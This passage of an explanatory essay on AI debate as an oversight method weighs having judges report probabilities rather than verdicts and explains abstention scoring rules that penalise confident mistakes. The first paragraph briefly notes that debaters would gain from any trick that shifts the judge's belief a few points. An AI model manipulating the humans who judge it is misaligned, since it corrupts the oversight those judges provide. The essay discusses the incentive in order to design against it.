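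Asking judges to report a probability depends on their knowing how sure they are, and the human judges in the New York story experiment were overconfident. Debaters would also benefit from any trick that moves the judge a few points, whereas under a fixed threshold a trick helps only if it changes the verdict. But reporting a probability preserves the most information, and people can still apply the 95 percent threshold when they decide whether to act on the answer.

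Developers can also give debaters a reason to admit uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 20/21, the penalty is 20 points, the same as the ratio of costs for bag seven. A model that is 93 percent sure would lose about half a point on average by answering, so it should say it doesn't know. At 97 percent, it would gain about a third of a point on average.

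A model can respond to this incentive correctly only if it knows how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent rule, makes clear that the rule doesn't give the model this knowledge. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests several wordings of such rules on open models. As its title suggests, a model may say "I don't know" more often without saying it at the right times.

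These rules also require known answers. Developers can use them to train a model on questions they can check, then hope that what it learns carries over to questions they can't. Nobody can check an answer about bag seven without testing the powder again, so a judge who is stuck at 93 percent should ask for that test before asking for another round of debate.
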